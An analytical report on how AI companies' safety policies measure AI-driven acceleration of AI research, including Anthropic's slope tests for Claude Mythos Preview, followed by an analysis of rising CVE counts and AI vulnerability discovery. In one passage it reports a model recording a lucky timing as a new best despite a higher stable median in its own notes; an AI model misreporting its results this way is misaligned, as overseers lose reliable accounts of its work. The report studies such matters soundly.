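How much of a bend comes from AI matters in practice because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to the rate of AI progress in their voluntary safety policies. Each company describes the capabilities it considers most dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. All three include AI that speeds up AI research among these capabilities. Such AI could leave people too little time to understand one model before a much stronger one arrives.

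### Three rules for the same danger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The doubling must also be plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, because doubling the slope on a logarithmic scale squares the yearly factor. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

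OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets a higher threshold. A model crosses it by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. A superhuman AI researcher would also cross the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, still applied the framework, in that case to cyber risk.

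*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three policies and quotes the vaguest rule from Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. The rule is met only if the company has used the model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It contains no number or minimum duration.

| Company | Required pace | Baseline | Role of AI |
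|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline | The expected rate and the fastest extended rate, both without significant AI contributions | Plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI | Five times the baseline for several months | 2024 | The model causes the gain |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | The company has used the model to speed up development |

The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet its highest standard. Google DeepMind would apply its third security level. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development work, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends stronger protections for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone.

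The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, how to compare two of them, or how long "several months" is. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speedup would produce two and a half years of progress before the rule took effect. The essay also says that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside group evaluated. It proposes that companies instead halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. A threshold on capability level doesn't require a baseline or an explanation of what caused the progress. But two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times the longest horizon that METR's suite could reliably measure in spring 2026.

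### How Anthropic changed its baseline

Anthropic has reworded its rule more than once in 2026. Version 3.0, from February, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". According to the rule's version history (Anthropic, 2026), readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress in AI capabilities. The distinction matters because the 4x uplift that staff reported for Mythos Preview would have met a threshold based on productivity.

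By version 3.2, Anthropic was comparing progress with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic also compares progress with the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. The pace must now be double both rates. Anthropic also changed the condition that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration to "seems likely to lead". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross.

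The second comparison protects against a false alarm like the one the 2024 speed-up, which owed little to AI, might have caused. Doubling the public ECI's slope from before the speed-up would require 16.6 points a year, while doubling the slope from after it would require 31.

But the new wording also excludes a case that the old one covered. Suppose growth in compute slows, so that progress without AI would fall from 14 to 7 points a year, but AI keeps it at 14. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, which satisfies the rate condition in version 3.2. It does not satisfy the condition in version 3.4, which requires progress to be faster than before. Progress at a constant rate can therefore no longer cross the threshold, even if AI accounts for half of it.

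### The slope test for Claude Mythos Preview

The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first in which Anthropic tested for a change of slope. It used the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public one. The procedure follows Ho and colleagues:

1. Estimate scores from about 300 models, mostly in Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.
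2. Keep the best score for each Claude model across its thinking and effort settings, and drop every model that did not set a record.
3. Choose one of the three models before the newest as the breakpoint, and fit a line on each side of it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one, then repeat with the other two breakpoints.

The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the break is placed. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier slope hardly changes, so nearly all of the range comes from the later one. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on a single two-month gap between two models, which is far too little to establish a lasting rate.

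Anthropic checked whether the ratio held when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also gave each score an error bar by estimating the whole index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95 percent of the results. Mythos Preview's error bar is large because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model precisely.

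These error bars are probably still too narrow. Any two samples of 80 percent of the benchmarks share most of their benchmarks, so their results differ less than results from two separately chosen sets would. For a simple average, the spread across such samples is only half the true standard error. An analyst should therefore double the error bars, but Anthropic mentions no such correction. The refits also cannot show the effect of benchmarks missing from the collection. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths.

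The most useful check was a walk-forward analysis, in which Anthropic re-estimated the index at each past release date using only the data available then. Later data tend to shift the newest scores, so every new model might seem to bend the trajectory upward when it first appears. If earlier models had also seemed to do this at the time, the bend at Mythos Preview would be weak evidence that progress had sped up. Anthropic describes this check but publishes no figures from it. It concludes that the trajectory did bend upward, though by an amount that "varies significantly" with the data and method.

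Anthropic treats the test mainly as a way to rule out a problem. It argues that if overall progress has not sped up, we can be reasonably sure that AI has not sped it up either. This reasoning is sound only if the test would detect a real acceleration and if other inputs kept growing at their old rates. With so few models after the break, the test would probably miss an acceleration of 20 or 30 percent.

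### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

The ratios ranged from just below the doubling that concerns Anthropic to well above it, so Anthropic's conclusion depended largely on what had caused the speedup. Anthropic gave four reasons, which it calls independent, for believing that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

| Reason | Can outsiders check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People, not AI, made the advances behind the gains that Anthropic could identify | Only the reviewers to whom Anthropic gave more detail | Researchers may misjudge how much AI helped them |
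| The bend reflects help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview | Yes, from the dates | Earlier models may have helped |
| A 4x gain in productivity produces less than 2x progress | Partly, because Anthropic has not published its elasticity | Redwood Research estimates that about 5x would be enough |
| Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions shrank on inspection | No | Anthropic mainly followed up positive claims |

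Only the first reason directly addresses what caused the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are "research-sensitive". Researchers can usually say who had an idea, but they may be much worse at judging how many more experiments they ran because AI wrote the code. METR's 2025 trial showed how unreliable such impressions can be.

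The second reason is the easiest to verify, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a cause of the change in slope. A model's help takes time to show in any scores, so its predecessors could still have contributed. Because of the same delay, the April test could not measure what Anthropic most needed to know, which was how much the new model would speed up the development of the next ones.

The fourth reason is informative even though outsiders cannot check it. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified, although it had at first appeared to make the discovery independently. Such help still saves time, but it is weaker evidence that AI has started to direct research.

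Anthropic based its overall verdict mainly on its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview, rather than on the slope. In the qualitative judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, since the model already beats the best human results on the company's automated research tasks. In one failure, the model ran about 160 further experiments after finishing an optimisation task, many with identical code, then recorded a lucky 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although the stable median in its own notes was about 7.58. Outside testers found that, on an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but was overconfident and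 tested its hypotheses too little.

thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks that Anthropic is probably right but that it has less reason for confidence than it claims. Anthropic had said that it would investigate further if it detected an acceleration, and he replies: "Dare I say that acceleration has been detected." He also questions a standard under which a fourfold gain in productivity causes little concern because the threshold is around fortyfold. And he notes a shift in the comparison. At first Anthropic discusses a doubling relative to past progress, and later it asks whether the model will make the next year's progress twice as fast, without making clear what that would be twice as fast as. On replacing junior staff, he argues, the evidence no longer rules the capability out, though it doesn't establish it either. One of 18 employees surveyed thought that the model could already replace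 an entry-level researcher or engineer.

### Later models and the missing downward evidence

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 lay 1.0 point above this line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview had almost no time to affect Opus 4.7, so this result shows little about Mythos Preview's contribution to research. It does suggest that not all of Anthropic's models had moved to a faster trend.

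If the rate of progress had doubled after Opus 4.6, the next model would have been only 2.3 points above the trend line by April. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That gap could reflect a much faster pace, but a one-off jump would explain it just as well.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher and the test includes only models that set records. To estimate how much this exclusion matters, we can hold the old line fixed, start the later line from it at Opus 4.6, and compare two fits. The ratio is about 3.6 when the later line is fitted to Mythos Preview alone and about 2.3 when Opus 4.7 is included.

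After an unusually good model, the filter therefore removes evidence that the old trend has continued. Rising 13.6 points a year, the old trend line would take about five months to reach Mythos Preview's score. Until then, releases on that line would not change the ratio, however many there were. The first one to set a new record could then lower the ratio abruptly. In the same calculation, a model exactly on the old line in early October would reduce it from 3.6 to about 1.15.

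There are good reasons to leave out small and cheap models, but Opus 4.7 was a major release. Reporting each release's distance from the old trend line, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7, avoids the problem. Another remedy is to run the test twice, once on record-setting models and once on all major releases, and to distrust a bend that appears only among the record-setting models.

Claude Opus 5, from late July, shows how fragile the filter can be. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, compared with 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 therefore counts as a record because of a 0.8-point difference, which is less than a tenth of the interval's width. If the scale did not shift between system cards, the old line would have reached about 159 by then, putting Opus 5 about 3 points above it, although the interval includes the line.

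The frontier had also risen by only about one point since April. Over the eight months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, progress averaged about 26 points a year, 1.9 times the old slope of 13.6. That ratio is much lower than most of the ratios from April, because a jump affects an average less over a longer period.

METR's October assessment, which included unreleased models, produced the same figure of 1.9. In April, the measured pace was clearly above double at some breakpoints, but Anthropic denied that AI was responsible. By October, METR thought that AI was mostly responsible, but its estimate of the pace was just below double, with a margin of error too wide to settle whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic's policy requires only that a substantial role for AI be plausible, and METR's evidence meets that standard. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed,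 so it could apply before the estimate passes 2.

The result also depends on which companies' models are counted. The policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without limiting them to Anthropic's models, and the public index for all companies has risen only about 1.1 times as fast since GPT-5 as before it.

### A common threshold for all companies

Anterola and colleagues try to replace the three rules with one that outsiders could apply. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months:

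pace = (score of new model − score of earlier model) ÷ years between their releases

threshold: pace ÷ baseline ≥ 5, with at least three months between the releases

Both models must come from the same company, and each must have set a company record. If releases come less than three months apart, the calculation goes back to an earlier model. The baseline covers a fixed period because, if it moved forward with the data, steady acceleration would keep raising it and the ratio might never reach 5.

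The researchers choose five because they consider it the lowest standard that all three companies have in effect already accepted. Their argument compares the extra progress that each rule allows before it takes effect:

extra progress = (pace ÷ baseline − 1) × duration

Under Anthropic's rule, twice the normal pace for 12 months gives (2 − 1) × 12, or 12 months of extra progress. Under OpenAI's rule, five times the normal pace for "several months" gives (5 − 1) × 3, also 12 months, if "several" means three. The two results match for both linear and exponential growth, as long as progress has the same slope in both companies' baseline periods.

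However, the match holds only for those durations. Three years at twice the normal pace would produce three years of extra progress without crossing the fivefold threshold. A limit on extra progress itself, such as 12 months, would cover both a short burst and a long, moderate acceleration.

Applied to Mythos Preview, the rule goes back to Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6 was only 61 days old. Anterola and colleagues read the scores from Anthropic's chart, 161 for Mythos Preview and 145 for Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier:

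pace = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Their baseline is the slope from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.66. Anthropic's fitted slope of 13.6 is another reasonable baseline. The table also shows the ratios without the three-month minimum.

| Baseline | Since Opus 4.5 (134 days) | Since Opus 4.6 (61 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 16.4 points a year | 2.7 | 3.3 |
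| 13.6 points a year | 3.2 | 4.0 |

All four ratios are between 2 and 5, so Mythos Preview did not cross the proposed threshold. Under Anthropic's rule, the pace was high enough, at least over these few months, and the verdict depended on what caused the acceleration.

The finding that the ratio is below 5 is more secure than the finding that it is above 2. With the baseline of 16.4, Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points over Opus 4.5, instead of 16, for the ratio to reach 5. If it had gained only 4 points less than it did, the ratio would have been 2. Opus 4.5 itself scored about 4 points below a straight line from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6. Measuring the gain from that line instead of from Opus 4.5's actual score gives a ratio of almost exactly 2.

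The release date also has a large effect on the ratio. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8 instead of 2.66. Using the day staff got the first early version would give 3.9, although a fair comparison would also need the internal date for Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues prefer internal dates but acknowledge that these are not always public. They warn that a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold, and suggest that outside audits may then be necessary.

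The choice of baseline period could also change the conclusion. The AECI baseline starts in March 2024, about when progress on the public index sped up. If Anthropic's models sped up then by the same factor as the public index, 1.85, their earlier rate would have been about 8.8 points a year. With that rate as the baseline, the ratio for Mythos Preview would be 4.9.

### A measure that looks backward

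All these calculations use past progress. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company makes the gains in a new model before that model can help with research. They expect progress to be faster still once the model can help, which makes their threshold a cautious minimum that companies should be willing to accept. "Cautious" here means slow to conclude that a company has crossed the threshold. This is a weakness for anyone who wants an early warning, because the rule takes effect only after a year's worth of extra progress.

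The delay would matter most if a feedback loop had started, because the company would already be using the stronger model to build its successor by the time the slope had clearly changed. But a backward-looking ratio can also exaggerate the danger. If a new method produces a single jump, progress over the next few months may be slower than the measured pace, as it seems to have been between April and July 2026.

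Anthropic's rule partly avoids the delay by including a doubling that the company expects. The company can then act earlier, but the rule replaces a calculation that others can repeat with the company's own forecast. Evidence such as the share of research that AI leads or the results of trials could support that forecast, and a change of slope in the scores could later confirm or contradict it.

### Whether the cause should matter

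Anthropic restricts its rule to acceleration caused by AI because it wants to detect a feedback loop early. A company can also speed up by hiring more people, buying more chips or improving its tools, but the risks differ. Acceleration that depends on buying chips tends to end when the money runs out, while acceleration that comes from AI doing research could strengthen itself. A rule based only on the overall pace would apply to all of these causes equally, and it might have taken effect in 2024 because of a new training method.

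Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause. A model that makes it easier to attack computer systems or build biological weapons is no less dangerous if people, rather than AI, designed it, and defenders have less time to prepare either way. The researchers still consider it useful to identify the cause, and suggest checking whether benchmarks related to AI research are also improving much faster and whether the use of compute has changed. But they think the rule should depend on the pace alone when the cause is uncertain.

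The strongest argument for ignoring the cause is that anyone with the scores can calculate a rate, but determining what caused it requires confidential information from a company with a large interest in the answer. In April, outsiders could not check Anthropic's most important reason. METR later examined internal evidence on the question, but this took 11 weeks and required Anthropic's cooperation. A rule that applies only after such an investigation can easily take effect too late.

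Identifying the cause of an acceleration still matters when the consequence of crossing the threshold is severe. If companies had to halt development, a false alarm caused by a clever new training method would be very disruptive, and they would have strong reasons to dispute the measurement. A false alarm would cause little disruption if they only had to publish more data and admit outside investigators. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. A threshold based on pace alone would suit that purpose, and crossing it would first trigger an investigation of the cause.

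Such a rule would have to measure the pace over a long enough period to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the baseline is 13.6 points a year and each score is as uncertain as Opus 5's. Even if the pace has not changed, two scores three months apart will show at least a doubling about 16 percent of the time. With scores a year apart, this would almost never happen, or about 2 percent of the time if the true margins of error were twice as wide. A fivefold pace over three months is as unlikely to appear by chance as a doubling over a year, because both require an extra gain of 13.6 points.

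## Software vulnerability counts

Unlike capability scores, which come from tests set in advance, counts of software vulnerabilities record finished work, because each entry is supposed to be a real flaw that somebody found in a product. The number of flaws published each month roughly quadrupled between January and October 2026, and many people attribute the increase to AI. This change of slope is far larger than any in the capability indices, but the count also depends on how organisations report and number flaws.

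### From a flaw to a published record

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break the security of software or hardware. Most public counts come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which authorises hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities, mostly software makers and security organisations, to number flaws and publish a short record of each. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes the records and adds analysis, such as a severity score.

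The count can rise at several steps while the rate of discovery stays the same:

| Step | What can raise the count |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies that used to fix their own finds quietly start asking for CVE numbers |
| Numbering | New authorities join, or old ones start to number minor faults and past advisories |
| Publication | An authority clears a queue |
| Analysis | The NVD catches up, which raises counts of analysed flaws only |

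Suppose a company receives 1,000 valid reports a month but can publish only 800. After a year, 2,400 reports are waiting. The company then hires people and publishes 1,200 a month. Its monthly count rises by half, stays there for a year while the queue empties, and then falls to 1,000. An analyst would see a speed-up and a slowdown, though the rate of discovery never changed.

AI has made these queues longer. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. The software's maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 flaws. Only 733 advisories had received identifiers, about one for every seven reports. A CVE count therefore lags well behind discovery, and it can keep rising after discovery has slowed.

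### Totals and forecasts

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals from the CVE Program's own records, by date of publication. The table adds them up.

| Period | CVEs published | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | 2,054 |
| 2023 | 28,312 | 2,359 |
| 2024 | 39,718 | 3,310 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 3,983 |
| January to March 2026 | 14,615 | 4,872 |
| April to June 2026 | 20,289 | 6,763 |
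| July to September 2026 | 36,933 | 12,311 |
| October 2026 | 17,004 | 17,004 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly vulnerability count grew at a rate that would double it in about 32 months. Between January and October 2026, the monthly count doubled about every four and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, the second slope is about 7 times as steep as the first.

Other counts differ slightly. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports nearly 17,500 new NVD entries in October. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,222 CVEs for the year as of 13 November, while the tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning. Late publications and rejected records still change the counts for the newest months, so Poleg (2026), in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, re-reads the last three months at every update.

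The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes yearly forecasts of vulnerability counts. Its forecast for 2024 was more than 6,000 too low, according to DIGIT (2026). For 2025 it predicted 41,000 to 50,000, and it counted 49,972 (Computer Weekly, 2026). For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives a median of 59,427 and a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Although this interval is wide, two more months at October's pace would take the 2026 total to about 123,000, above the upper limit.

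FIRST's revised mid-year forecast was still too low. In June it expected about 66,000 CVEs for 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but the count passed that figure in September. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) fitted a smoothing model to daily counts up to the end of April and predicted 5,784 CVEs for October, about a third of the actual number. By autumn the counts clearly no longer followed the old pattern, but the forecast errors do not explain why.

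### Shocks to the count

The Linux kernel team became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024 and then gave CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes. According to Epoch AI, this raised the counts for 2024 and 2025. The monthly total rose from 2,582 in January 2024 to 4,991 in May and fell back to 3,075 in June. The total for 2024 was 40 percent higher than for 2023, but at least part of that increase came from the kernel team's numbering rather than faster discovery.

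A similar change explains much of the rise in early 2026. Gamblin found that GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, published 4,313 CVEs from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier. GitHub had enlarged its team and was giving CVE numbers to advisories that previously had only its own identifiers. VulnCheck, which assigns CVE numbers to flaws that no other authority has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Together the two published 4,339 more CVEs than a year earlier. Epoch AI's table shows a total increase of 4,324 for the same months, so all the other authorities published almost exactly as many as the year before.

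That doesn't prove that AI had no effect before May. Some of GitHub's new CVE numbers may belong to newly discovered flaws, and *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) lists GitHub's increase among signs of AI-assisted discovery. Declines at some authorities also hid gains at others. Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins, published 1,391 fewer CVEs. The backlog of old advisories is a good explanation for the spring increase, but it doesn't explain the autumn increase well, because Gamblin's forecast already assumed that GitHub and VulnCheck would keep up their new pace, and October exceeded it by more than 11,000.

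A single CVE numbering authority can cause a brief change in the monthly total. In November 2025 the total fell to 3,009, a quarter below the previous November. Gooding (2025), in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, attributes the drop to a few large authorities, including Patchstack, which was moving its internal systems. The total then reached 5,432 in December, so a trend line starting in November would have shown a steep rise.

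The NVD's backlog of unanalysed records, which began to build up in early 2024, reduces the number of records with NVD severity scores but not the number published. YesWeHack's *Tip of the AIceberg, prioritising prioritisation in aviation* (2026) reports that a US government watchdog blamed the backlog on mismanagement at NIST. In April 2026 NIST moved about 29,000 older entries into a "Not Scheduled" category, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). A count of only fully analysed records would show a fall unrelated to the rate of discovery.

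Missing severity ratings can also create an apparent rise in serious vulnerabilities. In August 2022, 1,303 of the 2,301 records in Epoch AI's table had no severity rating, and 483 were rated high or critical. In January 2023, only 29 had no rating, and 1,047 were rated high or critical. The number of serious vulnerabilities appeared to double in five months, while the total number of records fell by 10 percent.

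Some CVE records are also not separate flaws. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares 48,175 CVEs for 2025 with 44,146 flaws in VulnDB, a commercial database from the security firm Flashpoint, and concludes that at least 4,000 CVEs were not distinct vulnerabilities. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, an increase of 8 percent, while the CVE total for the same months rose 48 percent on a year earlier, to 34,904. Stricter rules or slower processing at Flashpoint may explain part of the gap.

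### A regression for counts

The broken-line model from earlier needs two changes before it suits counts. Growth in counts is usually proportional, so the line belongs on a logarithmic scale. The scatter also grows with the count, so the model has to say how. Negative binomial regression does both:

expected count μ = effort × exp(a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T))

variance = μ + μ² ÷ k

As before, T is the breakpoint and d is the change of slope. The multiplier "effort", called an offset, makes the model describe flaws per unit of effort, for example per reviewer. If the count doubles while the number of reviewers grows by half, the count per reviewer rises by only a third.

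An analyst testing whether machines have taken over the search should leave spending on AI out of the offset for search effort, just as research effort should exclude the compute of AI agents. Spending should be included when the question is whether a new model searches better than an old one. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

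The number k controls the extra scatter. When k is very large, the last term disappears and the variance equals the mean. This is the Poisson model, the standard choice for independent events. At 4,000 CVEs a month, a Poisson model predicts a scatter of √4,000, or about 63. If the real scatter is 400, every standard error is about six times too small. In 2025 the monthly totals had a standard deviation of 587, or 283 without November and December, which were unusual. CVEs are not independent events, since authorities publish them in batches and on fixed days.

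At the growth rate of 2025, about 4,530 CVEs would have appeared in March 2026, but the actual number was 5,923. This is 21 standard deviations above expectation under a Poisson model, but only about 2 under a negative binomial model with k = 47, which reproduces the scatter of 2025. Under the second model, an analyst who checks every month should expect to see an excess this large now and then.

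Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits Poisson models to monthly counts since 2017, using the BIC to decide whether to include a break. It finds that growth increased in October 2022, before AI could have been responsible. An increase is plausible, but using a Poisson model with the BIC makes it too easy to accept a break. The BIC penalty for a break is between 9 and 10 points for this many months. Even without November and December, the variance in 2025 was about 20 times the mean, so a break that reflects only noise would typically improve the Poisson fit by 20 points or more.

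None of this casts doubt on the overall rise. The count for October 2026 is about 16 standard deviations above the old trend, even with k at 47. Correlated errors would reduce that figure but could hardly remove a threefold excess, so explaining the excess is harder than showing that it exists.

### What AI has found

Early AI discoveries were far too few to affect the total. In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 flaws from Big Sleep, its AI tool for finding bugs. That month, the finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, found 18 real flaws besides those the organisers had planted. Authorities published 3,498 CVEs in the same month.

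Firefox is the clearest case of a large gain that the software's makers confirmed. According to Gamblin, Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla patched in Firefox 148, and a newer model found 271 bugs that Mozilla patched in Firefox 150. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of 2026, up from 73. Many of the 271 bugs probably shared a CVE number or never received one, so the CVE count understates what AI found.

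Daniel Stenberg, lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, closed the project's reward programme in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Mythos Preview later examined curl's code and reported one genuine flaw of low severity and four false positives. Epoch AI notes that several AI scanners had reportedly checked the code already. Stenberg saw no evidence that the new model found more than earlier tools had.

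The number of flaws claimed for Glasswing is much larger than the number on public record. Anthropic said that by 22 May Mythos Preview had helped find more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count of flaws disclosed to open-source projects as 1,596 as of that date. In an early search, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. By 9 November VulnCheck's count was 442, less than half a percent of the year's total. VulnCheck also complains that Anthropic's published records do not reconcile.

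However, credits miss most of the flaws that partners find with the same tools, because a record that says "reported by Google" would not show that AI was involved. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to its Chrome browser, against 11 in the equivalent update a year before. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google's own staff found 401 of the 433, and that Chrome's director of engineering attributed the increase to better AI models and the accompanying investment.

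Estimates of AI's share differ widely. According to NDTV, VulnCheck could credit AI tools with only 1,061 flaws from January to June 2026, or 3 percent of the CVEs published. Josh Bressers, also of VulnCheck, says that AI research accounts for most of the current flood of vulnerabilities. The 3 percent is best treated as a minimum, and Bressers's estimate is an expert's judgement that nobody has yet checked against a sample of records.

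### Ways to isolate automation

Following the same projects throughout removes the effect of new authorities. Epoch AI counted only high and critical flaws at 21 large software makers and open-source organisations. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. Across all authorities, the increases were 57 and 99 percent. The larger increase at organisations that GitHub's backfill didn't affect is good evidence of a real change in discovery.

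Empirical Security objects to analysts who pick a set of authorities, add up their counts and report a spike. When it examined the 100 most prolific authorities separately, it found a recent acceleration at only 24. Its analysis came before the steepest part of the rise, and AI would not reach every authority at once, but the objection is fair, and analysts have to choose the set before they see which authorities' counts rose.

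Poleg (2026), in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, tracks 20 vendors and finds that the rise was already under way in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Partners used the model before the announcement, which may explain the increase in March, but earlier models or other causes must explain any increase before that.

Severity ratings help show whether the extra flaws are trivial. In Epoch AI's data, 41 percent of CVEs were high or critical in 2025 and 50 percent in October 2026. Trend Micro (2026), a security company, writes that the critical share has roughly halved, but Epoch AI's table shows it rising from 8.3 to 9.5 percent over the same period. They may be using ratings from different sources. An analyst should use ratings from only one source, but even then a software maker may rate its flaws differently once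 it has hundreds to publish.

The age of flaws when they are found can help show whether vulnerability counts are rising because of better searching or worse software. The typical flaw should be old if AI is finding what people overlooked, and new if companies are shipping more faulty code, perhaps because AI wrote it. CVE records give the date a flaw was published, not when it was introduced, so measuring its age requires searching the project's history for the change that caused it. The Firefox bugs were largely old, which suggests better searching.

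The share of invalid reports matters because people still have to check them. A team that can examine 100 reports a month confirms 10 flaws if 10 percent of the reports are valid, and 90 if 90 percent are. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's practical advantage may lie mainly in fewer false positives and more accurate judgments of which flaws are serious. Such an improvement is still a gain from automation, but it would appear as a jump that ends when the valid share nears 100 percent.

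Counts from a steady team are useful too. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, a group of specialist bug hunters, once found only a few flaws a year in software that now yields several every week. New rules for numbering vulnerabilities cannot explain that increase, though a larger budget might.

### Estimating what remains from overlap

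When two groups search the same program independently, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many flaws it contains. Biologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. If group A finds a third of group B's flaws, it has probably found about a third of all of them:

total ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ flaws that both found

Suppose human researchers find 120 flaws, an AI system finds 90, and 30 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360. Together they have found 180 different flaws, so about 180 remain. The total is uncertain, with a range of roughly 270 to 440, because the estimate depends on only 30 shared finds.

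The estimate is too low when some flaws are easy for everybody to find. If there are 100 easy flaws, of which each group finds 60 percent, and 900 hard ones, of which each finds 5 percent, then each group finds 105 flaws and the two groups have about 38 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 290 flaws, when there are 1,000. Using two AI systems built on similar models would probably make this error worse, since they are likely to miss the same flaws.

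Overlap also helps in estimating how many flaws people would have found without AI. If they would soon have found a flaw anyway, AI has made its record appear earlier without adding to the eventual total. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the OpenSSH team, whose software secures remote logins, has seen "a number of cases" in which a different researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. The team doesn't give a rate, which the estimate would require.

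### Whether the rise must reverse

A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a better search eventually uses up the supply. Suppose that developers add 4,000 new flaws a month across all software and that people find 1 percent of the existing stock each month. The stock settles at 400,000, where discoveries match additions. AI then raises the monthly share to 4 percent:

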